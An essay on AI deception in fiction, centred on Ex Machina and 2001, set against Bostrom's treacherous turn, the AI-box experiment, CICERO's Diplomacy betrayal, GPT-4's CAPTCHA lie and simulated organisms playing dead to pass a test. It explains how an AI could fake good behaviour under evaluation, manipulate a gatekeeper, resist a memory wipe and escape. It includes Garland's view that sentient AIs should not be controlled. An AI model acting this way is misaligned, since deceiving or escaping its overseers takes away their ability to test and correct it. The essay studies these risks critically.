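# AI Deception as Drama: Ex Machina, the Treacherous Turn and the Failures Fiction Leaves Out

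## What a treacherous turn is and how a con story works

Stories about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on a machine winning the trust of the people who have to judge it and then betraying them. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava charms the programmer testing her and gets him to help her escape. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named this event the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence*. In his account, an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real aims once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

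People who study the risks of AI also worry about problems other than deception. They use the word misalignment for any case in which an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its makers or users did not intend, and many such cases involve no lying. Yet much of the fiction is about a machine that fools its evaluators, the people who decide whether to trust it, release it or shut it down. This is partly because Bostrom's argument already has the structure of a confidence trick, and partly because of what makes a scene hold an audience.

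### Bostrom's argument

Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the blog of the philosopher John Danaher, breaks the more general case for worry behind the treacherous turn into three claims. First, the first superintelligent machine might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Second, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis). Third, whatever its final goal, a clever machine will find some intermediate goals useful, such as acquiring resources, including those humans live on.

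The natural response to a possibly dangerous AI is to test it in a closed environment and let it out only if it behaves well. Danaher calls this the safety test objection, and the treacherous turn is Bostrom's answer to it. Luke Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes the key step in that answer, that "behaving nicely while in the box is a convergent instrumental goal". This means that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to behave nicely while it is confined. An unfriendly AI that understands its position will therefore pass the test just as a friendly one would, because it knows people won't let it out otherwise, so the test can't show which kind of AI it is.

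Bostrom tells this as a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an abridged excerpt from the book, to illustrate his point that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Over some decades, driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents fall. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and the statistics support them. Then a team building a general machine intelligence tests it in a closed sandbox, and its behaviour inspires more confidence the smarter it gets. Anyone who still objects faces a long record of false alarms, industries with money at stake, researchers who have waited their whole careers for this, and excellent test results. The team lets the machine out, and it destroys them and everyone else.

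LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on a forum with a long interest in AI risk, gives two reasons why the change would come at that point. A weak agent gets more by trading with others than by trying to rob them, but that may no longer be true once it is strong. A weak agent also has operators who can switch it off or rewrite its goals, so it has an incentive to seem friendly until they can no longer do either.

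Suppose, for example, that before any test an evaluator gives an 80% chance that the system is safe, a 15% chance that it is unsafe and too clumsy to hide the fact, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe and able to fake good behaviour. Safe systems and fakers pass every test, while clumsy ones eventually fail. After a very long run of passes, the evaluator can rule out a clumsy system, and her confidence that the system is safe rises to 80/85, or about 94%. More tests can't raise it further, because a faker would pass those too. If the system is instead smart enough that any unsafe version could fake good behaviour, the starting odds are 80% safe and 20% faking, and a perfect record leaves her confidence at 80%. The tests therefore stop providing evidence of safety at the stage when she most needs it.

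Danaher thinks this reasoning has a troubling consequence. If good behaviour might always be a pose, then no amount of it can rule out a treacherous turn, and for all anyone knows a dangerous AI already exists and is waiting to act. He suspects that Bostrom, who likes to adjust probabilities to evidence, would want to lower his estimate of the danger after enough reassuring results, but notes that the chapter never says so. The sums above suggest that good behaviour should lower the estimate only to the extent that a dangerous machine would have been unlikely to behave the same way. Much then depends on how likely it was in the first place that the machine was faking. More tests of behaviour cannot settle that, but other evidence, such as how the system works inside, perhaps could.

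Bostrom warned against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. In one of his variations, the machine does not care about its own survival. It deliberately malfunctions in an interesting and reassuring way, and the engineers shut it down. They believe they have learned something from the failure, so they put more trust in the next system, which has much the same goals. In another variation, the AI deceives nobody, at least at first. Its makers give it the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While it is weak, it can do that only by answering questions well, being charming and earning money, and it does so sincerely. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

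The electrode machine takes a treacherous turn by Bostrom's definition without having told a lie. Later definitions mostly exclude such cases. A current one-sentence definition on LessWrong requires that the system "has been pretending to be aligned", and Muehlhauser reserves the term for systems that detect when someone is monitoring them and change their behaviour to suit. The term has therefore shifted towards systems that deceive, which are also the kind the films show.

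### What counts as deception

"Deception" can mean several things when a computer program does it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of known cases, defines it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The survey looks at whether the behaviour forms a regular pattern that we would call deceptive in a person, and whether the system was optimising for some other result, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, when it produced the falsehood. It leaves open whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires.

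This definition is broad. It excludes simple error, so a chatbot that makes up a fact by accident has misled someone but has not deceived them. It includes most other ways of misleading people, including two habits of language models that don't look like scheming. One is imitation. Models learn from human writing, which contains false beliefs, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and they repeat them. The other is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever they are talking to, whether or not that person is right.

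A con needs something narrower, which this report calls strategic deception. It means causing false beliefs in someone as a means to a goal. Park and colleagues give a clear example. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it got a person to solve the puzzle by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The lie was a means to that goal because the person might well have refused to help a bot. In the knuckles example, no further goal depends on whether the reader believes the claim. Sycophancy is harder to classify. Park and colleagues count it as deception because it serves an end, approval, but a system that has learned that users like agreement can agree with them without any plan about what they will believe.

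One example that resembles a con comes from *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances in a fight for territory. Meta trained CICERO, its system for playing the game, to be largely honest. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to invade. CICERO had planned to betray England before it made the promise, so a change of mind can't explain the betrayal.

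Even so, CICERO took no treacherous turn. It tricked a rival inside a game, and there is no sign that it hid its aims from Meta to get out of the laboratory. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* points out that an AI can knowingly give people false information in many situations and for many reasons. It is much more specific for an AI to perform well in training because it has secret goals that only deployment could satisfy, which is what Bostrom described and what Ava does.

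### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an artificial general intelligence researcher, thinks that a machine ordinarily could not fake human values, or would not need to. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he imagines a system that grows from below human intelligence to the human level. Its teachers train it consistently and thoroughly in human values through real interactions with people, and it has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet their requests. He says such a system will very likely come to actually hold human values, because holding them is a simpler problem than faking them for a learner with limited resources.

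Some of Goertzel's reasons come from everyday life. A web of lies gets complicated fast, and people who live for years in a foreign culture usually end up adopting its ways sincerely, which is less tiring than acting. He also responds to Bostrom's point that human values are so intricate that a machine is unlikely to hit on them by chance, arguing that anything so intricate must also be very hard to fake. He allows that the thesis may hold for some kinds of machine more than others, and it covers intelligence only up to the human level. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the journal version of the essay, describes the thesis as only "semi-formalized".

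Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, identify where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. In their account of Bostrom's story, the AI is at first too simple for its odd values to matter. At a middling level of intelligence, it realises that its values differ from ours, that we would reprogram it if we knew, and that it can pretend to share ours. Later it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Goertzel doubts the middle stage. He thinks a moderately intelligent machine with bad values will probably do something bad before it has learned both that people object and how to hide it, and that its makers, who are still more intelligent than it is, will notice. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble", as Goertzel had not named it.

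There are two separate claims here. The first is that a well-taught machine will come to have good values because faking them takes more effort than having them. The second, which Baum and colleagues named, is that a machine with bad values will reveal them early. The second could be true even if the first is false.

The reply on LessWrong is that many training tasks reward a system for being more capable in general, but few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has. If so, skill, including skill at passing tests, may develop faster than good values, and the period in which a clumsy system could stumble may be short. A deceptive system also needs to fake only what the evaluators check, not all of human morality.

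A case that Muehlhauser retells shows how little that can take. Around 2001 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation his program paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually worked out that the test environment always fed the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, in effect playing dead until the test was over. He randomised the inputs, and the organisms began performing the tasks that sped them up only some of the time; one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent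 and deleting the faster copiers as they ran.

These organisms had no mind and no web of lies to maintain. They only had to stop when they detected a particular input. That seems to me a difficulty for the idea that faking must be the harder path, at least where the test is narrow, though nobody was asking the organisms to imitate human values. The episode also partly supports Goertzel, since Ofria did notice and the organisms could not resist him. Baum and colleagues make the related point that the outcome depends on the judges as well as the machine, so a poor deceiver can succeed if nobody is looking closely.

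### The stages of a con

In a con story, a deceiver gains a victim's confidence and exploits it, and the victim or the audience then finds out. The victim is called the mark, and the reveal is the moment of finding out, when earlier events turn out to have meant something else. Danaher explains Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn with a small con. An ace pool player who wants your money plays badly for a couple of games. You relax and place a large bet on the next game, and he then plays properly.

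| Stage | The pool hustle | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mark | The hustler finds an opponent with money to bet | The AI needs whoever has the power to release it |
| Winning confidence | He loses a couple of games | It cooperates in the sandbox, more so as it gets smarter |
| The take | The opponent stakes a large sum | The researchers let it out |
| The reveal | He plays at full strength and collects | It acts on its real aims when nobody can stop it |

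A treacherous turn resembles a con closely in the middle but less so at the beginning and end. A hustler picks his mark, preferably someone vain or greedy, whereas the AI gets the evaluators it is given. They are experts whose job is to be suspicious, which makes them much better marks for a storyteller because they are harder to fool. The hustler also hides his skill, while the machine in Bostrom's sandbox can show plenty of skill as long as it hides what it plans to do with it.

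The two differ more in the reveal. The hustler has to reveal his deception to collect his winnings. Bostrom's AI can wait until doing so carries no risk, and in the variation where the machine arranges its own shutdown, the engineers never learn that they were tricked. For a film of that variation to work as a con story, the audience has to know about the trick, because otherwise they would see only engineers completing a successful postmortem.

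The electrode machine fits the table badly. Its story has a mark of sorts and a horrible ending, but the machine's early helpfulness was not a trick, so a reveal would not change how we understand the earlier scenes.

### Hitchcock's bomb

Alfred Hitchcock gave the best-known answer to the old question of when to let the audience in on a secret. Futility Closet's *Hitchcock’s Bomb Theory* (2023) reprints it from François Truffaut's book of interviews, *Hitchcock* (1967). Some people are chatting at a table with a bomb underneath. If the audience doesn't know about the bomb, it watches a dull conversation and then gets a shock when the bomb explodes. But if the audience has seen an anarchist plant the bomb, knows it will go off at one o'clock, and can see a clock on the set that reads a quarter to, the same conversation makes people want to shout at the characters to stop talking about trivial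 matters. Hitchcock reckoned that the uninformed audience gets fifteen seconds of surprise and the informed one gets fifteen minutes of suspense.

Suspense, then, is the expectation that what we believe may soon change, and surprise is the change when it comes (economists have since built a formal model of both). The informed version of the scene also uses dramatic irony, in which the audience knows something a character does not. Hitchcock was not the first to see this. David Bordwell's website on cinema (2013) describes an article by a writer named Edwards, from the year Hitchcock started work at a studio in Islington, that already features a hero trying to recover his strength and get away before a box of dynamite explodes. According to Bordwell, Hitchcock repeated in articles and interviews from the 1930s on that a situation grips us more if we know more than the characters do.

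Hitchcock thought a filmmaker should keep the audience in the dark only when the unexpected ending "is, in itself, the highlight of the story". Many con stories rely on such an ending. They deceive the audience along with the other marks, and the pleasure comes from going back over the earlier scenes and seeing what was really happening.

A treacherous turn can create either suspense or surprise, which must be a large part of its appeal to screenwriters. If the audience learns the machine's real aims early, every friendly answer it gives in the safety test becomes alarming. Otherwise, the same answers seem friendly until the ending changes their meaning. The writer does have to add a deadline, such as a release date or a scheduled shutdown, because Bostrom's machine strikes "without warning or provocation" and his account gives no way to tell how long is left.

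### Failures that need no deceiver

Many of the ways in which AI can go wrong offer no such secret, since no one in them is hiding anything. Five of them matter for the comparison with fiction, and some researchers think they matter more than the treacherous turn does:

- A misspecified goal is one that the makers stated wrongly or incompletely, so that a system does harm by pursuing just what they asked for.
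- Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without doing the thing that the measure stands for.
- Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true.
- Incoherent error is harmful behaviour that serves no steady aim, good or bad.
- Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence step by step, as institutions come to depend on AI, with no single act of betrayal.

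These categories overlap. Park and colleagues worry, for instance, that sycophantic chatbots could lull people into handing over more and more authority, so that a conversational fault would lead to a slow loss of control. Deception can also enter a failure that began without it. Bostrom's electrode machine starts with a misspecified goal, and it has a reason to lie only if it thinks of the electrodes before it is strong enough to use them.

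## Ex Machina: the evaluator is the one deceived

All three main characters in *Ex Machina* deceive somebody, and the machine probably tells fewer outright lies than the man who built her. Alex Garland wrote and directed the film, his first as director. Caleb Smith, a young programmer at the search-engine company Blue Book, wins a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan Bateman. Nathan has built Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a partly transparent body, and wants Caleb to judge whether she is conscious. By the end of the week, Nathan is dead, Ava is in a city, and Caleb is trapped in the house.

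Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* has a synopsis and a transcript of the released film's dialogue. A copy of Garland's screenplay, which differs from the transcript in places, is on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. The screenplay's stage directions show what Garland wanted the audience to notice and what to miss.

### One lie after another

Caleb arrives believing that he won a staff lottery. Halfway through the film he realizes this can't be true, because nobody would choose the examiner at random and risk getting someone unqualified. Nathan admits it at once and says he picked the most talented coder in the company because he needed someone who would ask the right questions. This is also a lie, as Nathan actually used Caleb's search history to select him as a decent young man with no family and no girlfriend. The second lie works better than the first,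 partly because it flatters Caleb and partly because Caleb thinks he has just caught Nathan lying.

Caleb and Ava talk through a glass wall, with Nathan's cameras on them. In their second session, she complains that he learns about her while she learns nothing about him, and he tells her that he is single and that his parents died in a car crash when he was 15. In the third, she puts on clothes to hide her machinery, says she would like to go on a date with him, and tells him that his "micro expressions" show he is attracted to her. Caleb becomes suspicious and asks Nathan whether he programmed Ava to flirt as a distraction, the way a stage magician uses a pretty assistant. Nathan assures him that Ava isn't pretending to like him.

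Meanwhile the house keeps losing power. Each time, the cameras shut off and every door locks, so that nobody can open the house by cutting the electricity. Nathan blames the men who installed the generators. During a cut in the second session, Ava tells Caleb that Nathan is not his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the lights come back, she is talking about books as though she had never stopped. That evening Nathan asks what happened while the cameras were off, and Caleb says nothing did. This is his first lie to Nathan, and he now shares a secret with Ava.

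Ava later tells Caleb that she causes the power cuts herself, by reversing the flow of electricity through her charging plates. In the screenplay, the audience sees signs of this before she tells him. The lights dim one night when she touches a charging plate, and her hand goes to another plate just before the cut in the fourth session. That second shot appears on one of Nathan's monitors while he sits in front of them, so he may know as well.

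Nathan carries out the next deception in full view of Caleb, who watches on a silent video feed as Nathan, drunk, goes into Ava's room and tears up one of her drawings. Nathan uses the quarrel as cover to put a battery-powered camera on her shelf that will keep recording when the power fails, but Caleb sees only cruelty. According to a note in the screenplay, viewers will have seen Nathan place the camera before he explains the trick, but will have thought he was drunkenly steadying himself.

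Nathan then mentions that he plans another model after Ava and that the upgrade will erase her memories. Caleb gets him drunk, takes his keycard and changes some code on his computer. In the screenplay, the words "POWER PROTOCOLS" are briefly visible as he types. He then opens a folder of old recordings and finds earlier androids, one of them demanding to know why Nathan won't let her out. Kyoko, Nathan's silent servant, peels off some of her skin, revealing that she is an android too. These discoveries probably make most viewers stop wondering what Caleb typed.

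The next day, during another power cut, Caleb tells Ava his plan. That night he will get Nathan drunk, take his keycard and reprogram the security system, and at ten o'clock she must cut the power. But that evening Nathan won't drink. He plays Caleb a recording of the conversation and says the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. Then the power goes off. Caleb explains that he had guessed Nathan was watching, and that he reprogrammed the locks the day before he told Ava the plan, so the doors now open in a power cut.

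Nathan knocks Caleb down and orders Ava back to her room. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes, and he says yes. She has already claimed that she can spot a lie, and the screenplay includes a close-up of Nathan's micro expressions before she runs at him. Kyoko stabs him in the back and Ava kills him. Ava asks Caleb to stay where he is, covers herself with skin from the earlier androids, and leaves him shouting for her behind a locked door. She departs on the helicopter that was coming for him.

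Ava's beliefs along the way are partly guesswork, since Garland never gives direct access to her thoughts.

| Stage | What Caleb believes | What Nathan believes | What Ava seems to believe | What the audience believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lottery | He was lucky | He has picked a man Ava can use | Nothing about the lottery | Caleb was lucky |
| Sessions 1 to 3 | He is judging Ava's mind | Ava will try to win Caleb over | Caleb may be a way out | Caleb is the judge, though the flirting is odd |
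| The power cuts and the warning | Nathan is hiding something | What happens in the cuts is worth recording | She can speak freely | Nathan is the villain |
| The change to the locks | The doors will open in a power cut | The doors will still lock | Caleb will change the locks tonight | Caleb has altered something |
| Nathan's disclosure | Ava may have used him, but she can still get out | He has won | Caleb will come at ten | The escape has failed |
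| The escape | He has saved Ava | He can force her back | Nathan will never release her | Caleb has saved Ava |
| Caleb left behind | Ava has abandoned him | Nathan is dead | She doesn't need Caleb | Ava may never have cared for him |

The film critic Richard Alleva observes in Commonweal that each deception in the film sits inside a larger one, and that the largest is Garland's own. Until the last scenes, the audience takes Ava for a maiden in distress and Caleb for the knight who will rescue her, then learns it has been cheering for a man who was fooling himself. In Hitchcock's terms, Garland has mostly chosen surprise. There is some suspense, because the audience knows by the middle of the film that somebody is lying to Caleb, but it suspects the wrong person.

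The Story Department's *Ex Machina’s Secrets Show Garland’s Directing Genius* points to one of the clues, a moment in the fourth session that is easy to miss on a first viewing. Caleb tells Ava about Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. One day she walks out, sees a blue sky and learns what colour is like. Caleb says that the computer is Mary in the room and the human is Mary outside it. Ava realises that the story is about her, and a slight change in her face, which is not in the script, shows that she dislikes it.

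### What Nathan was testing

In a Turing test, a person talks to a machine without seeing it, and the machine passes if the person can't tell it from a human. Caleb objects early on that he shouldn't be able to see Ava. Nathan answers that she would pass that version easily, and that the real test is whether Caleb still feels she is conscious when he can see she is a robot. Garland explained in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that someone he had asked to find fault with the script pointed out that a Turing test needs blind controls, so he wrote a speech to say that Ava's test is what comes afterwards. When the writer Jonathan Zap called it a Turing test in an interview, Garland corrected him to "a sort of post Turing test", because Turing's own version is mainly a test of language and may not be evidence of sentience.

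Caleb also points out that playing against a chess computer can show whether it makes good moves, but not whether it knows what chess is. Similarly, conversation can show that Ava talks like someone with feelings without showing that she has any. Nathan's hidden test avoids this problem by measuring whether she can get Caleb to help her escape, whatever she feels about him. Nathan says Ava was "a rat in a maze" whose one way out was Caleb, and that to use him she would need self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy.

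This is good evidence that Ava can plan and that she understands Caleb, but much weaker evidence that she is conscious, which the test was supposed to determine. Charles Ofria's simulated organisms passed a test by playing dead, and they had no minds. Ava's performance is far more complicated, but a system that felt nothing and only predicted what would move Caleb might in principle do the same. Nathan concludes from her success that she is "true AI", and Caleb, who raised the chess problem earlier, is by then too upset to bring it up again.

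Roess (2016), in *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review for a psychology journal, finds a worse defect in the test: Nathan requires deceit to pass, so any machine that passes will be manipulative. An Ava who answered honestly and waited for the verdict would have failed. She also had little to gain from passing under Nathan's rules, because he was already talking about the next model before Caleb had given his opinion. Escape was the only outcome certain to let her keep her memories.

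So Nathan looks for manipulation, finds it, and dies anyway. He is right about Ava, but his test is badly designed. To see whether she can recruit an accomplice, he gives her a real one, in a building whose doors depend on software that a programmer could change. His safeguard, a hidden camera, records the plan down to the hour, but by then Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Nathan has studied Caleb closely as someone Ava could deceive, and has apparently given little thought to whether Caleb could deceive him. He also overlooks Kyoko, who stabs him with a kitchen knife.

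Alleva thinks Ava had achieved what Nathan wanted about two-thirds of the way through, and asks why Nathan didn't declare the test a success sooner. The order of events weakens this objection. Nathan hides the camera the night before the fifth session, and Caleb doesn't describe the escape to Ava until the sixth, on his last full day. Before then, Nathan has evidence that Ava can make Caleb fond of her, but not that he will break her out. Afterward, Nathan has only a few hours to stop the experiment. He foolishly spends some of that time teasing Caleb about a drink, though this is in character.

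### Caleb as the audience's stand-in

Garland agreed with Zap that Caleb is "a surrogate for the audience" in many respects. He connected this to the game Nathan plays with Caleb, in which Nathan presents himself as someone Ava needs rescuing from. Since the audience sees events largely as Caleb does, the act works on them too. In an interview with NPR, Garland called this a "meta-game" and wondered whether we ever see what Nathan is really like, or only a man choosing to appear predatory and threatening. Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, faced the same problem. He said in the South China Morning Post's *Alex Garland's Ex Machina is a man-vs-machine tale* that a big part of his job was to figure out what Nathan does on purpose and what he does by accident.

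Some of it must be an act, such as the quarrel over the drawing. But this only partly excuses Nathan. He really has locked Ava up and intends to wipe her memory, and the recordings of the earlier androids were made before Caleb came.

Garland plays a similar trick on the audience with Ava's body. He told NPR that the film is meant to show something unambiguously a machine and then gradually remove the viewer's sense that it is one, even though the machinery stays visible. The sound design helps by adding a pulse something like a heartbeat to the noise of her moving parts. Garland also wanted a "slightly nursery" quality to suggest innocence. By the later sessions a viewer may well feel that she is a person. Whether Caleb would feel this was the question in the test Nathan told him about, and the same feeling makes him useful to Ava in the test Nathan kept from him.

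The story didn't need much money, because its big turns depend on a keycard, a shelf, a silent monitor and a lie. Garland told Scientific American that he had worked on the film for about 15 years and knew he would have to make it cheaply to pitch it at the intellectual level he wanted. It cost $15 million and took about $38 million at the box office. The crew shot it in six weeks, four at Pinewood Studios in England and two at a hotel in Norway. Ava's body required about 350 visual-effects shots, but the film has only a few speaking parts, nearly everyone stays in one house, and Garland didn't have to add action sequences to satisfy investors.

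### Ava, Bostrom's machine and the AI box

Ava is less like the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn than she first appears. That machine hides its aims, but Ava is fairly open about her main one, which is to leave. She tells Caleb that she has never left her room and would like to visit a busy traffic intersection, and she asks him why anyone should have the power to switch her off. Nathan assumes she wants to leave, and his whole test depends on it. If he is right, she deceives Caleb by faking affection for him.

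Several of Ava's most persuasive statements to Caleb are true. Nathan is not Caleb's friend, he lies, and she causes the power cuts. Even her suggestion that someone might switch her off is close to the truth. A con artist usually has to invent a threat or a prize, but Ava only has to tell Caleb about his situation and let him draw the wrong conclusion about her feelings. Her affection is also more believable because Caleb can check what she says about Nathan and keeps finding it true.

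The film comes closest to Bostrom's treacherous turn at the end. Ava cooperates with Caleb for as long as she needs him, then abandons him. Roess doubts that a machine as capable as Ava would do this. He cites research on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Over many rounds, players who return favours and sometimes forgive tend to beat those who exploit everyone, so Roess argues that a clever AI should see the value of keeping its only ally.

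How convincing this is depends on whether Ava expects more rounds. Roess gets some support from an exchange in the screenplay that isn't in the film's dialogue. Ava's battery lasts 26 hours, and Caleb plans to find her another charging plate within a day, so she would need him or somebody else quite soon. But Caleb is the only person alive who knows what she is, and if she means to pass for human among strangers, he could expose her at any time. A ruthless planner could easily decide to leave him where he was. Ava may also have had no plan for Caleb and simply wanted to go.

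Ava's task resembles a real game, now known as the AI-box experiment, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People kept asking him why we couldn't build an AI and keep it isolated in a computer, and he would reply that a superintelligence would persuade someone to let it out. When one of them said he could hardly imagine any words that would make him do it, Yudkowsky proposed the experiment. Yudkowsky would play the AI and the other man the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand, as firmly as he liked, to keep the AI in, and he would get $10 if he did so until the end. Neither was to reveal what they had said.

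Yudkowsky reports that he won, then won again against a second sceptic with $20 at stake. Later, people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, and stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He says he used no bribe and no special trick, and "just did it the hard way".

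If the report is accurate, Yudkowsky's three wins in five games suggest that a clever human can sometimes persuade a person who knows exactly what to expect. A machine much better at persuasion would presumably do better. The games don't show how often this would happen, because there were only five, the players volunteered, and letting an imaginary AI out of a box does no harm. The secrecy rule also means outsiders can't check whether his arguments would have worked with the world at stake.

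Ava's task is easier than Yudkowsky's in some ways. Caleb doesn't know that he is a gatekeeper, and he hasn't resolved to keep her in. She has a face and most of a week to win him over, and Nathan has picked a sympathetic opponent for her. But Yudkowsky's gatekeepers only had to agree to let him out, while Caleb has to get his employer drunk, steal his card and rewrite his security system. Nathan, who controls the door, never gives in to her. Garland's version may add to the game by showing that a prisoner doesn't have to persuade the most careful person in the building.

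Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he didn't want future sceptics to hear how he had won and say they would have handled it differently. Garland has to show the conversations in his film, so any viewer is free to think they would never fall for a robot.

### Ava as a prisoner

Garland told NPR that the film was "more in defense of artificial intelligence" and that its anxiety is directed at the humans. When Scientific American suggested that the film shows we won't be able to control the AIs we create, he disagreed and said we shouldn't be trying to control them, because if they are sentient they have rights. He mentioned an open letter that followed a January 2015 meeting of AI scientists in Puerto Rico. As he summarised it, the signatories would ensure that AIs do what we want, which he said is fine as long as the AIs are not self-aware. He does accept that AI is potentially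 dangerous and compares it in that respect to nuclear power, but he rather likes both.

If Garland is right, Ava is a captive who has done nothing wrong and whose jailer intends to destroy her memory. We don't normally think worse of a hostage for lying to the guards or charming a visitor who might help her escape. Much in the film supports this view. One of the earlier androids asks Nathan three times why he won't let her out, and in the screenplay she beats her hands against the glass until her arms break. Ava attacks Nathan only after he has lied to her about whether she will ever go free. SF Encyclopedia's *Ex Machina* treats the film as the story of how Ava learns to escape, and likens the rooms of discarded androids to Bluebeard's dead wives.

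The usual language of AI safety is a poor fit for Ava's case. She counts as misaligned, but the term doesn't settle whether her maker was entitled to what he wanted. Two viewers can agree on everything that happens on screen, yet one may describe it as a containment failure and the other as a jailbreak by an innocent woman.

The problem with Garland's reading is how Ava treats Caleb. He is not quite innocent, since he came to judge her, watched her on the cameras at night, and seems to have expected a girlfriend in return for rescuing her. But he took a large risk to save her, and she leaves him locked in a sealed building far from help. Sentience would give Ava rights, but presumably duties as well, and we would hold a human prisoner responsible for doing this to the person who freed her. Ava might reasonably fear that Caleb would give her away. That would explain what she did but not justify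 it, and she never says it was her reason.

Garland considered making Ava stranger. The screenplay has a shot from her point of view as she meets the helicopter pilot, with facial-recognition graphics around his face and his speech reduced to pulses of low noise. In the stage direction, the shot "feels completely alien". It isn't in the film, where music that Alleva describes as uplifting plays when she gets out. Alleva wonders why we should feel good about the liberation of "circuits and plastic". Garland could answer that Ava can be both alien and sentient, since he told Scientific American that a self-aware AI would not be like a human. But his argument for her rights is conditional on her being sentient, and nothing in the film, including Nathan's test, settles whether she is.

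Both readings can be correct at once. Ava may be a person with every right to leave and also a danger to the people around her, including whoever helps her. An evaluator could then wrong her by keeping her confined, but might be killed if he let her out.

### The trouble with the seduction

Many viewers have disliked the means Garland gave Ava to deceive Caleb. File 770's *Ex Machina Probes the Mind Within the Machine* complains that her looks follow a conventional and very white standard of beauty, and says it is no surprise that Nathan keeps "robot sex slaves". The film partly answers this by making Nathan responsible for both the looks and the captives. Caleb asks why he gave an AI a gender at all when she "could have been a gray box", and later asks whether Nathan based her face on the pornography Caleb looks at. Nathan more or less admits it. File 770 concludes that the film is less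 about how bad robots can be than about how terrible people are. Even so, Garland relies on the thing he is criticising to hold his audience's attention.

The romance gives a misleading picture of how a machine might deceive someone. It suggests that the danger depends on a beautiful body and a lonely young man, so that a grey box would be harmless or a happily married examiner would be safe. GPT-4 got a stranger to solve a CAPTCHA for it without any romance, and Yudkowsky, playing the AI in his AI-box experiment, used only text to persuade people to let him out. Alleva thinks Caleb should have been suspicious much earlier because the official experiment is so silly, and a viewer who agrees can blame the whole disaster on infatuation.

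Other reasons for Ava's success don't depend on the flirting. Nathan chose Caleb based on Caleb's search history, and Roess notes that a profile of someone's personality can make them easier to manipulate than any embarrassing secret would. Ava then asks Caleb whether he is a good person, when he badly wants to be one. She gives him true information that he can't get from anybody else, and a reason to keep it from Nathan. She asks for help but never proposes an escape plan. Caleb works out the keycard, the drink and the locks himself, which must make it harder for him to suspect that any of it was her idea.

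## 2001: A Space Odyssey: the audience knows more than the crew

In *Ex Machina*, the audience learns that Nathan has recorded the escape plan at the same time as Caleb. Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, also has two people who think they are plotting in private. But Kubrick reveals the spying while they are still talking, so the audience knows about it well before they do.

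David Bowman and Frank Poole are the two astronauts awake on the spaceship Discovery as it flies to Jupiter. Three scientists are asleep in hibernation, and a talking computer called HAL 9000 runs the ship. Bowman and Poole didn't expect to evaluate HAL, but halfway through the voyage they have to decide whether to switch him off.

### The fault that nobody can find

The audience meets HAL in a BBC television interview. According to the shot-by-shot log in Idyllopus Press' *Stanley Kubrick's Film 2001*, he says that "No 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information". Bowman tells the interviewer that HAL's programmers made him act as if he has feelings so that he would be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

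Later HAL asks Bowman whether he is having doubts about the mission. HAL mentions rumours of something dug up on the moon, the tight security, and the three scientists, who trained separately and came aboard already asleep. The audience has seen officials visit an alien monolith buried on the moon, so it knows the rumours are true. Bowman avoids the question by guessing that HAL is preparing a psychology report on the crew. HAL says that of course he is, apologises, and almost immediately reports that the AE-35, a unit that controls the antenna linking the ship to Earth, has a fault and will fail completely within 72 hours.

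Bowman goes out in a pod and brings the unit in, but he and Poole can't find anything wrong with it. HAL says he is puzzled too, and suggests putting it back and letting it fail so that they can trace the cause. Then Mission Control radios that HAL appears to have made an error, because his twin, an identical computer on Earth, disagrees with him. HAL answers that this sort of thing has come up before and has always been due to human error. This is a poor defence of his reliability, because if people blame a human for every discrepancy, the 9000 series will keep its perfect record however many mistakes it makes. Here two 9000s disagree, so at least one of them must be wrong, if only because someone gave it bad data.

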